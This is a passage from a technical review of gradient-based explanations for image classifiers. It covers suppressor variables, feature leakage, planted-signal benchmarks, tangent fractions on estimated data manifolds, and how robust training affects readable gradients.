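$$x_1 = y + n + e_1, \qquad x_2 = n + e_2,$$

where $n$ is random noise with variance 1 that affects both pixels, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with variance 0.1. The second pixel contains only noise, so by the definition it is the distractor.

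If $x_1 = 0.5$, either the label is $+1$ and the shared noise is about $-0.5$, or the label is $-1$ and the shared noise is about 1.5. The second pixel measures the shared noise, so if $x_2$ is near 1.5, the label is almost certainly $-1$.

For Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the ideal classifier is linear and its weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class means:

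$$w \ \propto\ \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \ \propto\ \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classifier subtracts the second pixel to cancel the noise in the first. Its accuracy is 98.9%, compared with 83% for the best classifier that uses only $x_1$. Yet the second pixel, which is independent of the label, accounts for 45% of the gradient's squared length.

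The error in the proof is giving the distractor part the same gradient for every class. The distribution of $x_2$ alone is the same for both classes, but once $x_1$ is known, the distribution of $x_2$ depends on the label, and so does the gradient of the density. For a mask that marks the same pixels in every image, it is enough for signal and distractor to be independent given the label. The density of each class is then a signal factor times a distractor factor that all classes share, so the distractor part cancels.

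The same example contradicts a supporting argument in the paper, that a robust linear model gives zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label. Least-squares regression of $y$ on the two pixels also gives weights in the ratio 1.1 to $-1$.

It is also a small example of classes on separate manifolds. Without $e_1$ and $e_2$, each class lies on a line in the direction $(1,1)$, and the ideal gradient is perpendicular to both lines. With the extra noise, the ideal gradient's tangent fraction is about 0.05. A good classifier's gradient is therefore almost normal to the data and lies partly along the distractor.

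In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) use a stricter definition of signal, which also requires the signal alone to give the same class probabilities as the whole image. This makes $x_2$ part of the signal, because ignoring it changes the probabilities. With this definition the theorem holds again for fixed masks, but it weakens the idea that a readable gradient highlights the object, because the signal can include background. For example, a patch of bare wall counts as signal if the classifier uses it to judge the lighting on a cat.

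### A signal that moves

Masks that change from image to image cause a further problem, even without a suppressor. The ten-pixel dataset shows this if we add faint Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, which makes the ideal classifier well defined everywhere. Its log-odds are

$$\log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{x_j/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{-x_j/\sigma^2}}.$$

At the image with a 1 in the third pixel, the gradient is approximately

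$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 1,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0\right).$$

The ideal classifier also leaks, but much less than the summing classifier. The label pixel accounts for 80% of the squared length of the ideal classifier's gradient, compared with 20% for the summing classifier.

The leakage comes from the positions of the other class's images. Changing the third pixel from 1 to $-1$ moves an image a distance of 2, but setting it to 0 and the first pixel to $-1$ moves it only about 1.41. The most likely alternatives from the other class therefore have their signal in a different pixel, so the ideal classifier's output must depend on those pixels too.

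BlockMNIST should not have this problem. The nearest image of the other class will usually have a different digit in the same block, because moving the digit to the other block would mean moving the patch too. An ideal classifier's gradient should therefore stay almost entirely on the digit, so the leakage in standard networks is a departure from the ideal. The simplified dataset is easier to analyse, but even an ideal classifier would show a small amount of leakage on it.

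### Should an explanation highlight a suppressor?

The literature on suppressors is older than Theorem 2. In 2017, *Learning how to explain neural networks* split the inputs of neural networks into a signal and a distractor that add together in the same pixels, rather than occupying separate regions. In the two-pixel example, the signal direction is $(1,0)$ and the distractor direction is $(1,1)$. A weight vector has to be nearly perpendicular to $(1,1)$ to cancel the distractor. The weights therefore depend on the distractor as much as on the signal, so an image of the weights does not show what the signal looks like.

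Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general two-feature case. If the noise in the features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the ideal weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative feature. With $c = 0.9$ and $s_1$ twice $s_2$, its weight is 1.8 times as large. Most of the other explanation methods analysed also gave the suppressor some importance.

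One exception is the pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. For the two pixels above, these covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\ 1.1x_1 - x_2) = 2.31 - 1 = 1.31, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\ 1.1x_1 - x_2) = 1.1 - 1.1 = 0.$$

Leaving out the suppressor is correct if one accepts Wilming and colleagues' requirement that an important feature be statistically associated with the label. They treat this definition as tentative, and one objection is that the classifier uses $x_2$, without which its accuracy would fall from 98.9% to 83%. The gradient gives the right answer for an engineer who wants to know what happens if that pixel's sensor breaks, but a doctor who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease needs the pattern.

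*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues for the doctor's view. Changing a suppressor changes the prediction but not the real-world outcome, so an explanation that highlights one can suggest a useless intervention. Bhalla and colleagues implicitly take the engineer's view, because their stricter definition counts the suppressor as signal. A gradient that highlights a suppressor is therefore correct under their definition but wrong under the doctor's.

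The problem extends to nonlinear classifiers. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start with two independent standard normal signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a label that is the sign of their product. The classifier sees $x_1 = s_1 + n$, $x_2 = s_2 - n$ and the suppressor $x_3 = n$. An ideal score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, and its gradient, written in terms of the original signals, is

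$$(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2).$$

The derivative with respect to the suppressor is zero only where the two signals are equal. Its mean square is 2, twice that of the derivative for either informative feature, so the gradient highlights the suppressor most on this dataset.

Their remedy, PatternLocal, applies the pattern method around one input at a time. It approximates the classifier there with a linear function, then measures how each feature varies with that function's output among nearby training examples. They calculate that the suppressor gets exactly zero in this example, but the calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the data spread about equally in every direction, so the method returns the gradient, including its weight on the suppressor. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood large enough to contain the shared noise but small enough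 for the linear approximation to hold.

### Images with suppressor pixels

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) turned the linear case into a benchmark, on which many popular explanation methods did poorly. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended it to nonlinear problems. Their 64×64-pixel images contain shapes made of four squares, as in Tetris. In the simplest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In a harder version, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match. In another, a single shape appears at a random position and rotation.

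The background determines whether pixels outside the shape can act as suppressors. If every background pixel has independent noise, no pixel outside the shape helps to predict the noise inside it. When Clark and colleagues blur the noise, neighbouring pixels vary together. A classifier can then estimate the background under the shape from the surrounding pixels and subtract the estimate, just as it subtracted $x_2$ from $x_1$. A third set of backgrounds comes from ImageNet photographs.

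In a 2023 comparison of sixteen explanation methods on three kinds of classifier, the methods often did no better than random numbers or a simple edge detector, which has no access to the classifier. Explanations could also differ greatly between classifiers trained on the same problem. In 2025, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal consistently gave less importance to irrelevant pixels than the other methods they tested on the same benchmark.

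In the version with fixed shapes, the mask includes the positions of both the T and the L in every image. A missing T is as informative as a visible L, so highlighting the empty corner is correct. On BlockMNIST, highlighting the place where another image has its digit counts as leakage, because the absence of a digit from the top block does not reveal the class. A correct mask therefore has to include places where an absence is informative, as well as visible objects.

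In a more recent experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one, they added a watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it carried information about the label. In another, they added it to half of each, and in the third they left it out.

The classifiers trained on the informative watermark used it. Their score on a standard measure of classification, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with the class. All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the test image, even for classifiers trained on images without one, although one would expect them to highlight it much more for the classifiers that used it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45%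 of the variation in the importance of that region, while its relation to the label in training explained at most 3%.

At least two of the five methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, multiply derivatives by pixel values, which can make a bright watermark prominent whatever the classifier has learned. Consistent with this, the watermark received much less importance when bright areas had small numerical values instead of large ones. The experiment is strong evidence against using the pictures these methods produce to judge what a classifier has learned, but it does not show how the plain gradient would perform, because the plain gradient was not tested.

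### Distractors that vary

The "Hard MNIST" dataset of Bhalla and colleagues comes closer to providing what BlockMNIST lacks, because its images can change in many ways without changing the label. Each image has a large digit placed at random on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise that do not determine the label. Their other planted dataset consists of chest X-rays, with a small, barely visible patch of noise at a random position in every image of the "normal" class. When they moved the patches to the "pneumonia" class, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it was relying entirely on the patch.

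An explanation's score compares its highest-ranked pixels with an equal number of true signal pixels. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of the sets. In 2023, the input gradients of standard ResNet18 networks scored 0.117 on Hard MNIST and 0.017 on the X-rays, which means that roughly 21% and 3% of the highest-ranked pixels were true signal pixels. SmoothGrad scored 0.252 and 0.045.

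Feature leakage may explain why the gradient did so badly on the X-rays. The patch can be anywhere, so every part of an X-ray is somewhere the patch appears in another image. The mask is also hard to define for the "pneumonia" images, which are recognisable only by the absence of a patch.

Bhalla and colleagues responded by changing the classifier. Their method alternates between finding a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's output and retraining the classifier to give the same output when all the other pixels are a uniform colour. The resulting masks scored 0.461 on Hard MNIST and 0.821 on the X-rays, and the retrained classifiers agreed with the old ones on at least 99.5% of the original images. Because the masks come from a search rather than a gradient, these scores do not show that the retrained classifiers have better gradients. The scores are also little evidence about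 the old classifiers, which may have reached the same predictions in a different way.

The opposite manipulation is also possible. Bhalla and colleagues used an earlier method to train classifiers whose gradients were concentrated in the top left corner of every image. Such gradients would fail a test against a planted mask, even though the classifiers label the data as accurately as before.

### Knowing the data and knowing the classifier

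In all of these datasets, the designer knows which pixels carry the label but not which pixels the classifier uses. If a digit is recognisable from its top half, a classifier may ignore the bottom half, and an explanation that leaves the bottom half blank is then correct. Clark and colleagues allow for this with a measure that divides the importance inside the mask by the total importance. It penalises highlighting the wrong pixels but not omitting some of the right ones.

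*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the uncertainty by constructing the classifier along with the data. It sets the weights of small networks by hand, so a formula gives each input's contribution relative to a chosen reference input. This makes it a better test of whether an explanation describes a given network, but it cannot show what ordinary training produces.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains its networks in the usual way on tables with 20 columns, of which five or six determine the label and the rest are noise. It calculates the correct importance of each column by multiplying the derivative of the rule that generated the labels by the column's distance from its average. Unlike a mask, this also shows how large each importance should be. However, the benchmark therefore assumes one definition of importance, which has the same form as Input × Gradient.

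Researchers do not agree on what a distractor is outside planted datasets. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) tests its method on synthetic markers and then on ImageNet photographs, where it treats the fire in a picture of a stove as a distractor. Shapley values, which average a region's effect on the score over many combinations of visible regions, gave the fire an importance of 3.60, and the paper's own method gave it 0.85. But fires and stoves often appear together, so the fire would be part of the signal under the definitions of Srinivas and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues, and the lower importance would be wrong.

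## Natural images with an estimated manifold

The photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not come from a formula or generator, so researchers must learn a manifold, usually with an autoencoder, before they can measure a tangent fraction. They must also choose which images to train the classifier on and which to use when measuring its gradients. Bordt and colleagues trained and tested on autoencoder reconstructions instead of the original photographs. Srinivas and colleagues trained on the original photographs and used an autoencoder only to choose directions in which to perturb them. Peng and colleagues trained on real faces and measured gradients at faces generated by a GAN. These choices probably explain some of the disagreement between their results.

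### Training on reconstructed photographs

Bordt and colleagues used what they call the reconstructive approach where a generator would have needed a very long code to produce realistic new images. Reconstruction is easier because the decoder only has to work for codes that come from real photographs. Each reconstruction keeps the original photograph's label.

Every reconstructed image lies on the decoder's surface, so the decoder's Jacobian gives the tangent space of that surface as exactly as it does for MNIST32. But the images may occupy only a small part of the surface. For example, if a decoder has two code numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and every photograph in the dataset gets a code with $z_2 = z_1^2$, the reconstructed images lie on a curve, but the Jacobian gives a plane. A vector can lie in that plane and still be perpendicular to the curve. This could matter a lot for CIFAR-10, where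 the code had 144 numbers but Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of one class have only 10 or 20 dimensions.

In 2022 the CIFAR-10 classifier, a VGG16 network with 94.1% test accuracy, had gradients with a mean tangent fraction of 0.27 on the images in the user study. The random baseline is $\sqrt{144/3072} \approx 0.22$, so each tangent dimension held about 1.6 times as much of the gradient's squared length as each normal dimension. For the standard classifier on MNIST32, the ratio was 11, although its mean tangent fraction was a similar 0.31, because the random baseline there is lower.

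Input × Gradient did better on the same photographs, with a fraction of 0.43, or about 4.6 times as much squared length per tangent dimension. Its advantage on MNIST32 may have come from blanking out the black background, but photographs seldom have one, so that explanation is weaker here. Even so, a fair baseline for the product of a photograph and a random vector might still be above 0.22.

Bordt and colleagues applied the same approach to two medical datasets. One classifier sorted chest X-rays into normal and pneumonia with 89% accuracy, and another sorted retinal scans into healthy and diabetic eye disease with 92% accuracy. The paper gives the medical results only as plots. SmoothGrad had the highest fraction on both datasets, as it did on a set of handwritten letters and digits enlarged to 128×128 pixels. In the example X-rays, SmoothGrad highlighted an area near the lungs that the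 plain gradient missed. In the example retinal scans, other methods highlighted the pupil but SmoothGrad did not. No doctor marked the relevant areas, so these examples are weak evidence that the better-aligned pictures are also better explanations.

Adversarial training raised the gradients' tangent fraction on every dataset where it was tried. This agrees with the result on MNIST32, but the increase on real images is harder to interpret because of how autoencoders compress those images.

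### What the autoencoder contributes

The convolutional autoencoders in these studies shrink an image by a factor of eight in each direction, so the random baseline depends on how many code values replace each 8×8 block of pixels, which has 192 values in colour and 64 in greyscale.

| Images | Values per block | Code numbers per block | $k$ | $d$ | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | 9 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
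| Retinal scans | 192 | 8 | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 |
| Chest X-rays | 64 | 8 | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 |
| Faces, Peng and colleagues | 192 | 4 | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 |

In every row, $k$ is a design choice rather than a measured property of the images. Enlarging a retinal scan would give it more tangent directions, even though it would show the same eye.

Judging by the table, the doubtful X-ray baseline of 0.20 may have been calculated for eight code numbers per colour block, for which it is correct. Even if Bordt and colleagues did copy each X-ray into three identical colour channels, the tangent directions would also be grey. A random vector with equal values in all three channels would then have a baseline of 0.35, so a gradient could exceed 0.20 merely by being nearly grey.

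Smoothness can raise the fraction in the same way. For example, a decoder might use a single code number to set all four pixels of an image to the same brightness. The tangent direction is then $(1,1,1,1)$ and the baseline is 0.5. The vector $(3,1,2,2)$ has a tangent fraction of 0.94, while $(3,-1,2,-2)$, whose entries have the same magnitudes, has only 0.24. The first vector scores higher because its neighbouring values have the same sign.

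A decoder with a short code also tends to change neighbouring pixels together. Robust models' gradients look less like pixel noise than standard models' gradients do, so a larger fraction of each gradient might lie in the tangent space of almost any such decoder. To check this, one could measure the fraction of each gradient that lies in the tangent space at a different, randomly chosen photograph. If the fraction hardly fell, most of the apparent alignment would come from smoothness rather than from the particular image.

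The mismatched baseline in Simpson and colleagues' plots matters more here than it did for digits. They used 144 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and for FER2013, a dataset of facial expression images, and report that explanations made with the usual reference images fall well below the random baseline on CIFAR-10. That baseline should be at 0.047 instead of 0.22, so many of these explanations may be better than chance.

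For one FER2013 face, Simpson and colleagues' optimised reference image gave $t^2 = 0.95$, while four ordinary choices of reference image gave between 0.05 and 0.10. If they used FER2013 images at their original size of 48×48 grey pixels, the correct baseline for chance is 0.0625, and the explanations from the ordinary choices were close to it.

### Steps along and across the surface

In 2023 Srinivas and colleagues measured sensitivity to perturbations instead of tangent fractions. They trained an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code on CIFAR-10 and used it to estimate a tangent space at each image. They then drew a random vector, projected it into either the tangent space or the normal space, scaled it to a fixed length and added it to the image. They measured how far the classifier's output moved, and called this on-manifold sensitivity for tangent vectors and off-manifold sensitivity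 for normal vectors.

They repeated this for ResNet18 networks trained with a penalty on the length of the gradient, randomized smoothing or adversarial training, each at increasing strengths. All three methods gave much the same pattern. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to normal perturbations than to tangent ones. As the training became stronger, sensitivity to normal perturbations fell steadily, while sensitivity to tangent perturbations stayed almost constant. Eventually tangent sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

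Srinivas and colleagues call these stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the ideal, or Bayes-optimal, classifier. They recommend stopping robust training before the network becomes more robust than that classifier.

None of the training methods distinguishes tangent from normal directions, so it is not obvious why normal sensitivity should fall first. Srinivas and colleagues explain it by splitting the penalty on the gradient into two parts:

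$$\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{tangent}} f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{normal}} f\rVert^2.$$

The classifier needs some gradient tangent to the manifold to tell the training images apart, so reducing that part makes the fit worse. If the images lie exactly on the manifold, the fit does not depend on the part of the gradient normal to it, so the network can reduce the normal part without making the fit worse. This argument is not a rigorous proof that the reduction happens in deep networks.

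Taken literally, the argument predicts that even a tiny penalty eventually removes the whole normal gradient, but the measured sensitivity fell gradually. One possible reason is that photographs also vary a little in the directions that the autoencoder leaves out. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is a coarse feature with variance 1 and $x_2$ is an independent fine detail with variance 0.01. A linear model $ax_1 + bx_2$, trained with squared error and the penalty $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$, ends with

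$$a = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad b = \frac{0.01}{0.01+\lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Sensitivity to the coarse feature, $a$ | Sensitivity to the fine detail, $b$ | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 83% |

As in the experiment, sensitivity to the fine detail falls first, with little effect on the fit, and then sensitivity to the coarse feature falls and the fit collapses. But these data have no manifold. They only vary more in one direction than in the other. The CIFAR-10 curves are therefore good evidence that robust training removes sensitivity to low-variance directions first, and weaker evidence that the estimated manifold itself is special.

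In this example, the share of the gradient along the coarse feature keeps rising towards 1 even as the model becomes useless. Excessive robustness could raise a network's tangent fraction in the same way, so a high fraction alone would not reveal the problem.

The results for networks without robust training seem to conflict with those of Bordt and colleagues. For very small perturbations of equal length, a network that is more sensitive in normal directions has a tangent fraction below the random baseline, which is about 0.20 for a 128-number code. Yet the standard CIFAR-10 classifier trained on reconstructions had a fraction above its baseline. The perturbations may have been too long for the gradient to predict their effect.

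The training images may also explain the difference. A photograph contains fine detail that a 128-number code cannot store, and this detail is treated as perpendicular to the estimated surface. A network trained on photographs can learn to use this detail, but reconstructions lack it. Some of the measured off-manifold sensitivity may therefore be a response to real, informative features of the photographs.

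### Readable gradients and a diffusion model

To test whether the gradients in the middle stage were also the most readable, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is its denoised version of an image $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the vector

$$\frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

estimates the score, which in this context means the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy images' density. They measured how similar each classifier's gradient looked to this vector with LPIPS, a measure that compares two pictures through the activations of an image network and agrees well with human judgements.

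On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels, the similarity rose as robust training became stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength, then fell. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the similarity rose with robustness across a set of pretrained models, none of which was robust enough to show a decline. Pictures of the gradients showed the same pattern. They looked like noise at low robustness, followed the objects at intermediate robustness, and lost that structure at high robustness.

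This comparison does not need an estimated tangent space, so it supports the link between moderate robustness and readable gradients without relying on the autoencoder. It is less clear that the comparison supports the link with the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues use the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, in place of the ideal classifier's gradient because they take both to be tangent to the data manifold. But the appendix of Bordt and colleagues shows that just off a manifold, the score can be mostly normal to the manifold because the density falls so steeply with distance.

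The two pictures might also look alike simply because both trace the outlines of objects. A denoiser trained on noisy images will remove some fine detail from a clean photograph, so the difference $D(x,\sigma) - x$ probably contains many of the photograph's edges, and robust gradients follow edges too. If so, the similarity does not show that both pictures indicate the same class-altering changes.

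### Face classifiers

Peng and colleagues measured gradients during their reconstruction attacks. In these attacks, the attacker adjusts a GAN's latent code step by step to make a face classifier more confident that the generated face belongs to a chosen person.

In one experiment they used DCGAN, a GAN with a 100-number code, to attack a VGG16 network trained on 64×64 photographs of celebrities. They targeted 25 people with 1,000 generated images each and recorded the tangent fraction of the loss gradient every 10 steps for 1,200 steps. In another they used StyleGAN, with a 512-number code, to attack a ResNet18 trained on larger photographs. The fractions were only slightly above the random baselines, which were 0.090 for the first experiment and 0.058 for the second, and they stayed low throughout the attack even as the classifier grew more confident about the faces.

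On MNIST32, the fraction of the standard gradient in the tangent space was about three times its baseline. The most important difference from the face classifiers may be that the MNIST32 classifier was trained on images from the same manifold where Bordt and colleagues measured its gradients. The face classifiers were trained on photographs, and the attacker's GAN was trained on photographs of other people. The GAN's tangent spaces are exact for the faces it generates, but may differ from those of the photographs used to train the classifiers. The low fractions are therefore good evidence about the gradients an attacker encounters, but weaker evidence about gradients on photographs.

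For real photographs, Peng and colleagues estimated tangent spaces with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Here too the standard classifiers were close to chance, with tangent fractions of about 0.15 for a VGG16 and 0.175 for a FaceNet, a face-recognition network. They then fine-tuned both networks on 100 people's faces with an extra loss term that rewards a high tangent fraction. The table gives the results for FaceNet. Attack success is how often a separate face recogniser identified the reconstructed face as the intended person, and the second column is calculated from the mean fraction.

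| Tangent fraction on training faces | Squared length per tangent dimension, relative to a normal one | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (standard) | 1.5 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| 0.253 | 3.2 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| 0.339 | 6.1 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| 0.406 | 9.3 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

As the tangent fraction rose, pictures of the gradients showed more of the structure of a face. This comes closer to testing the manifold hypothesis than comparing standard and robust models does, because the training targets that fraction directly. But even random tangent vectors look structured, and nobody asked viewers whether the new pictures explained the classifier's decisions better.

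The first two increases in alignment made the attack slightly more successful, even though the classifiers had become less accurate. This suggests that the tangent part of the gradient carries useful information about each person's face. But the gain was under three percentage points, and Peng and colleagues ran only one attack on each network. At the highest fraction the attack did much worse, which they attribute to the loss of accuracy.

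Accuracy fell by 4.7 points in total. If the images of all the people lie on one surface, the surface is estimated correctly, and the noise is the same for every class, a classifier should be able to have tangent gradients without losing accuracy. Here the autoencoder compresses each 64×64 colour face to 256 numbers, which may remove some of the details that distinguish two similar people. The extra term would then discourage the classifier from using those details. Fine-tuning for 30 more epochs on about 2,700 photographs may also have reduced accuracy, and fine-tuning a network for equally long without the extra term would show by how much.

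Accuracy alone did not predict alignment. Peng and colleagues saved VGG16 networks at several stages of ordinary training on the faces of 1,000 people. Accuracy varied across these networks, but the tangent fraction stayed roughly constant. On MNIST32, the fraction rose quickly and then declined.

They could also raise the fraction during an attack, without changing the classifier, by averaging the loss gradient over 50 copies of the generated face, altered either with noise or by cropping, flipping and slight rotation. Against a ResNet18, the noisy copies raised attack success from 86.08% to 88.41%, and the other copies raised it to 91.32%. Averaging keeps what the copies' gradients have in common and cancels much of the rest, which evidently included a good deal of the normal part.

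### Ranking pixels without a manifold

In 2021, Shah and colleagues avoided estimating the manifold by using DiffROAR, a variant of the remove-and-retrain test that needs only the images and their labels. It checks whether the pixels with the largest derivatives are the most useful for telling the classes apart.

The test starts with a trained classifier and ranks the pixel values in each image by the size of their derivatives. One new dataset keeps the top $q$ percent of values in every image and sets the others to zero. Another keeps only the bottom $q$ percent. A fresh network of the same kind then trains on each dataset, and the score is the difference in test accuracy:

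$$\text{DiffROAR}(q) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } q\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } q\%}.$$

Training fresh networks matters because the original classifier was not trained on images full of zeros and might fail on them for that reason alone. The score is positive when the gradient ranks the more informative pixels first, negative when it ranks them last, and zero on average for a random ranking.

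ResNets trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) had negative scores, worse than a random ranking, whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the values. Simple fully connected networks did somewhat better, with positive scores on photographs of house numbers and scores near zero on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations increased the scores.

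A leftover normal gradient could produce a negative score, as an image of four pixels shows. Let the label $y$ be $\pm1$. The first two pixels always have the same value, $y$ plus noise with variance 1. The third and fourth pixels are each $0.8y$ plus their own independent noise with variance 1. A classifier with weights

$$(3,\ -2,\ 0.8,\ 0.8)$$

gives every image in this dataset the same score as one with weights $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ 0.8)$, because the first two pixels are equal. Both are ideal classifiers. The first ranks pixels 1 and 2 at the top, but they hold only one measurement between them, and a new classifier that sees only those two reaches 84.1% accuracy. A new classifier that sees only pixels 3 and 4 reaches 87.1%. With half the pixels kept, DiffROAR is therefore −3.0 percentage points.

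Projecting the first set of weights onto the subspace where the images lie gives the second set, and reverses both the ranking and the sign of the score. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also nearly equal, so large weights of opposite sign on neighbours could likewise rank uninformative pixels highest. This would connect the negative scores to the manifold hypothesis, but Shah and colleagues did not measure how much of their gradients was normal to the manifold, and they favour feature leakage as the explanation.

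The example also shows that a gradient can describe the classifier correctly and still get a negative DiffROAR score. With weights of 3 and −2, changing only the first pixel alters the classifier's output most. DiffROAR measures how much information the highlighted pixels carry about the label, and a new network may use that information in ways the original did not.

A new network could also recognise an object from the pattern of zeros. If the largest derivatives follow the object's outline, a dataset that removes them has zeros along that outline. When both datasets keep exactly half of the values, each has zeros exactly where the other has kept values, so both show the same shapes. The two patterns differ at smaller percentages, which are the ones where the ResNets' scores were negative.

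### How a poor estimate changes the fraction

Errors in the estimated tangent space can push the fraction up or down. If the estimate has too many dimensions, both the fraction and its baseline rise. If it has the right number of dimensions but points in the wrong directions, the fraction is too low for gradients that lie close to the true tangent space.

Suppose every direction in the estimated space is at an angle $\theta$ to the corresponding true one and leans towards a random normal direction. A gradient with a true tangent fraction $t$ then has a measured fraction $\hat t$ given, on average, by

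$$\hat t^{\,2} = t^2\cos^2\theta + (1-t^2)\sin^2\theta\,\frac{k}{d-k}.$$

The first term is the tangent part that the estimate still captures, and the second is the normal part that it captures by chance. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, 144 dimensions and an error of 60°, a perfectly tangent gradient has a measured fraction of 0.50. Standard and adversarially trained classifiers on MNIST32 have true fractions of 0.31 and 0.68. Under the same conditions, these would be measured as 0.24 and 0.37, which are much closer to the baseline of 0.22 than the true fractions are.

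Measuring such errors requires a case where the true tangent space is known. *How to track your tangent space* (November 2026) provides one inside a small neural network with 16-dimensional activations. The network was trained to add numbers modulo 53 while also reproducing a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. It learned to represent the sum as points on two circles, which together take up four dimensions, and the list takes up eight others.

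One estimate of the tangent space came from each activation's nearest neighbours. The other used the Jacobian of the network's earlier layers to map directions in the input space to directions in the activation space. The Jacobian method recovered the true tangent spaces almost perfectly, even when the input directions came from only four nearest neighbours. The estimates from neighbouring activations were noisier because some neighbours belonged to different pieces of the surface.

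On a circle centred at the origin, the vector from the origin to a point is normal to the circle, while the vectors that represent the list lie in their own tangent space. Keeping only the tangent part of each activation should therefore preserve the list and destroy the sum. With the Jacobian estimate it did, and accuracy on addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved the sum and destroyed the list. The nearest-neighbour estimate separated the two less cleanly.

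Nearest neighbours would probably do even worse on photographs. Spanning 128 tangent directions requires at least 128 neighbours, about 2.6% of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class. Such a large share of the class is unlikely to lie close enough together for the manifold to be nearly flat across it.

The Jacobian method's accuracy in the small network carries over directly to MNIST32 and to GAN images, but not to CIFAR-10. In the small network, the method uses the Jacobian of the layers that produced the activations. An autoencoder did not produce the CIFAR-10 photographs, so its Jacobian is exact only for the autoencoder's own surface.

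MNIST32 could help measure the remaining error. Someone could train a new autoencoder on its images, without using the original decoder, and compare the estimated tangent spaces with the true ones. The angles between them would show how much to correct the estimated fractions for digits. The errors are likely to be larger for photographs, because they have more detail and need longer codes.

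## Comparisons of generated images with photographs

The surface underlying MNIST32 has ten dimensions by design. The dimension of real images has to be estimated, and published estimates for the original MNIST digits differ by a factor of ten.

### Estimates from nearest neighbours

If images fill a $k$-dimensional surface evenly, doubling the distance from one of them takes in $2^k$ times as many neighbours. That is 4 times as many on a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used this relation to estimate $k$. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and we look at $n$ neighbours, the estimate at that image is

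$$\hat k = \left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{T_n}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at nearly equal distances give a high estimate, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its edge. Depending on $n$, the average over a dataset was 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ pixel values, so the random baseline for the tangent fraction would be between

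$$\sqrt{26/150528} \approx 0.013 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{43/150528} \approx 0.017.$$

A gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.1 would then be six to eight times better than chance.

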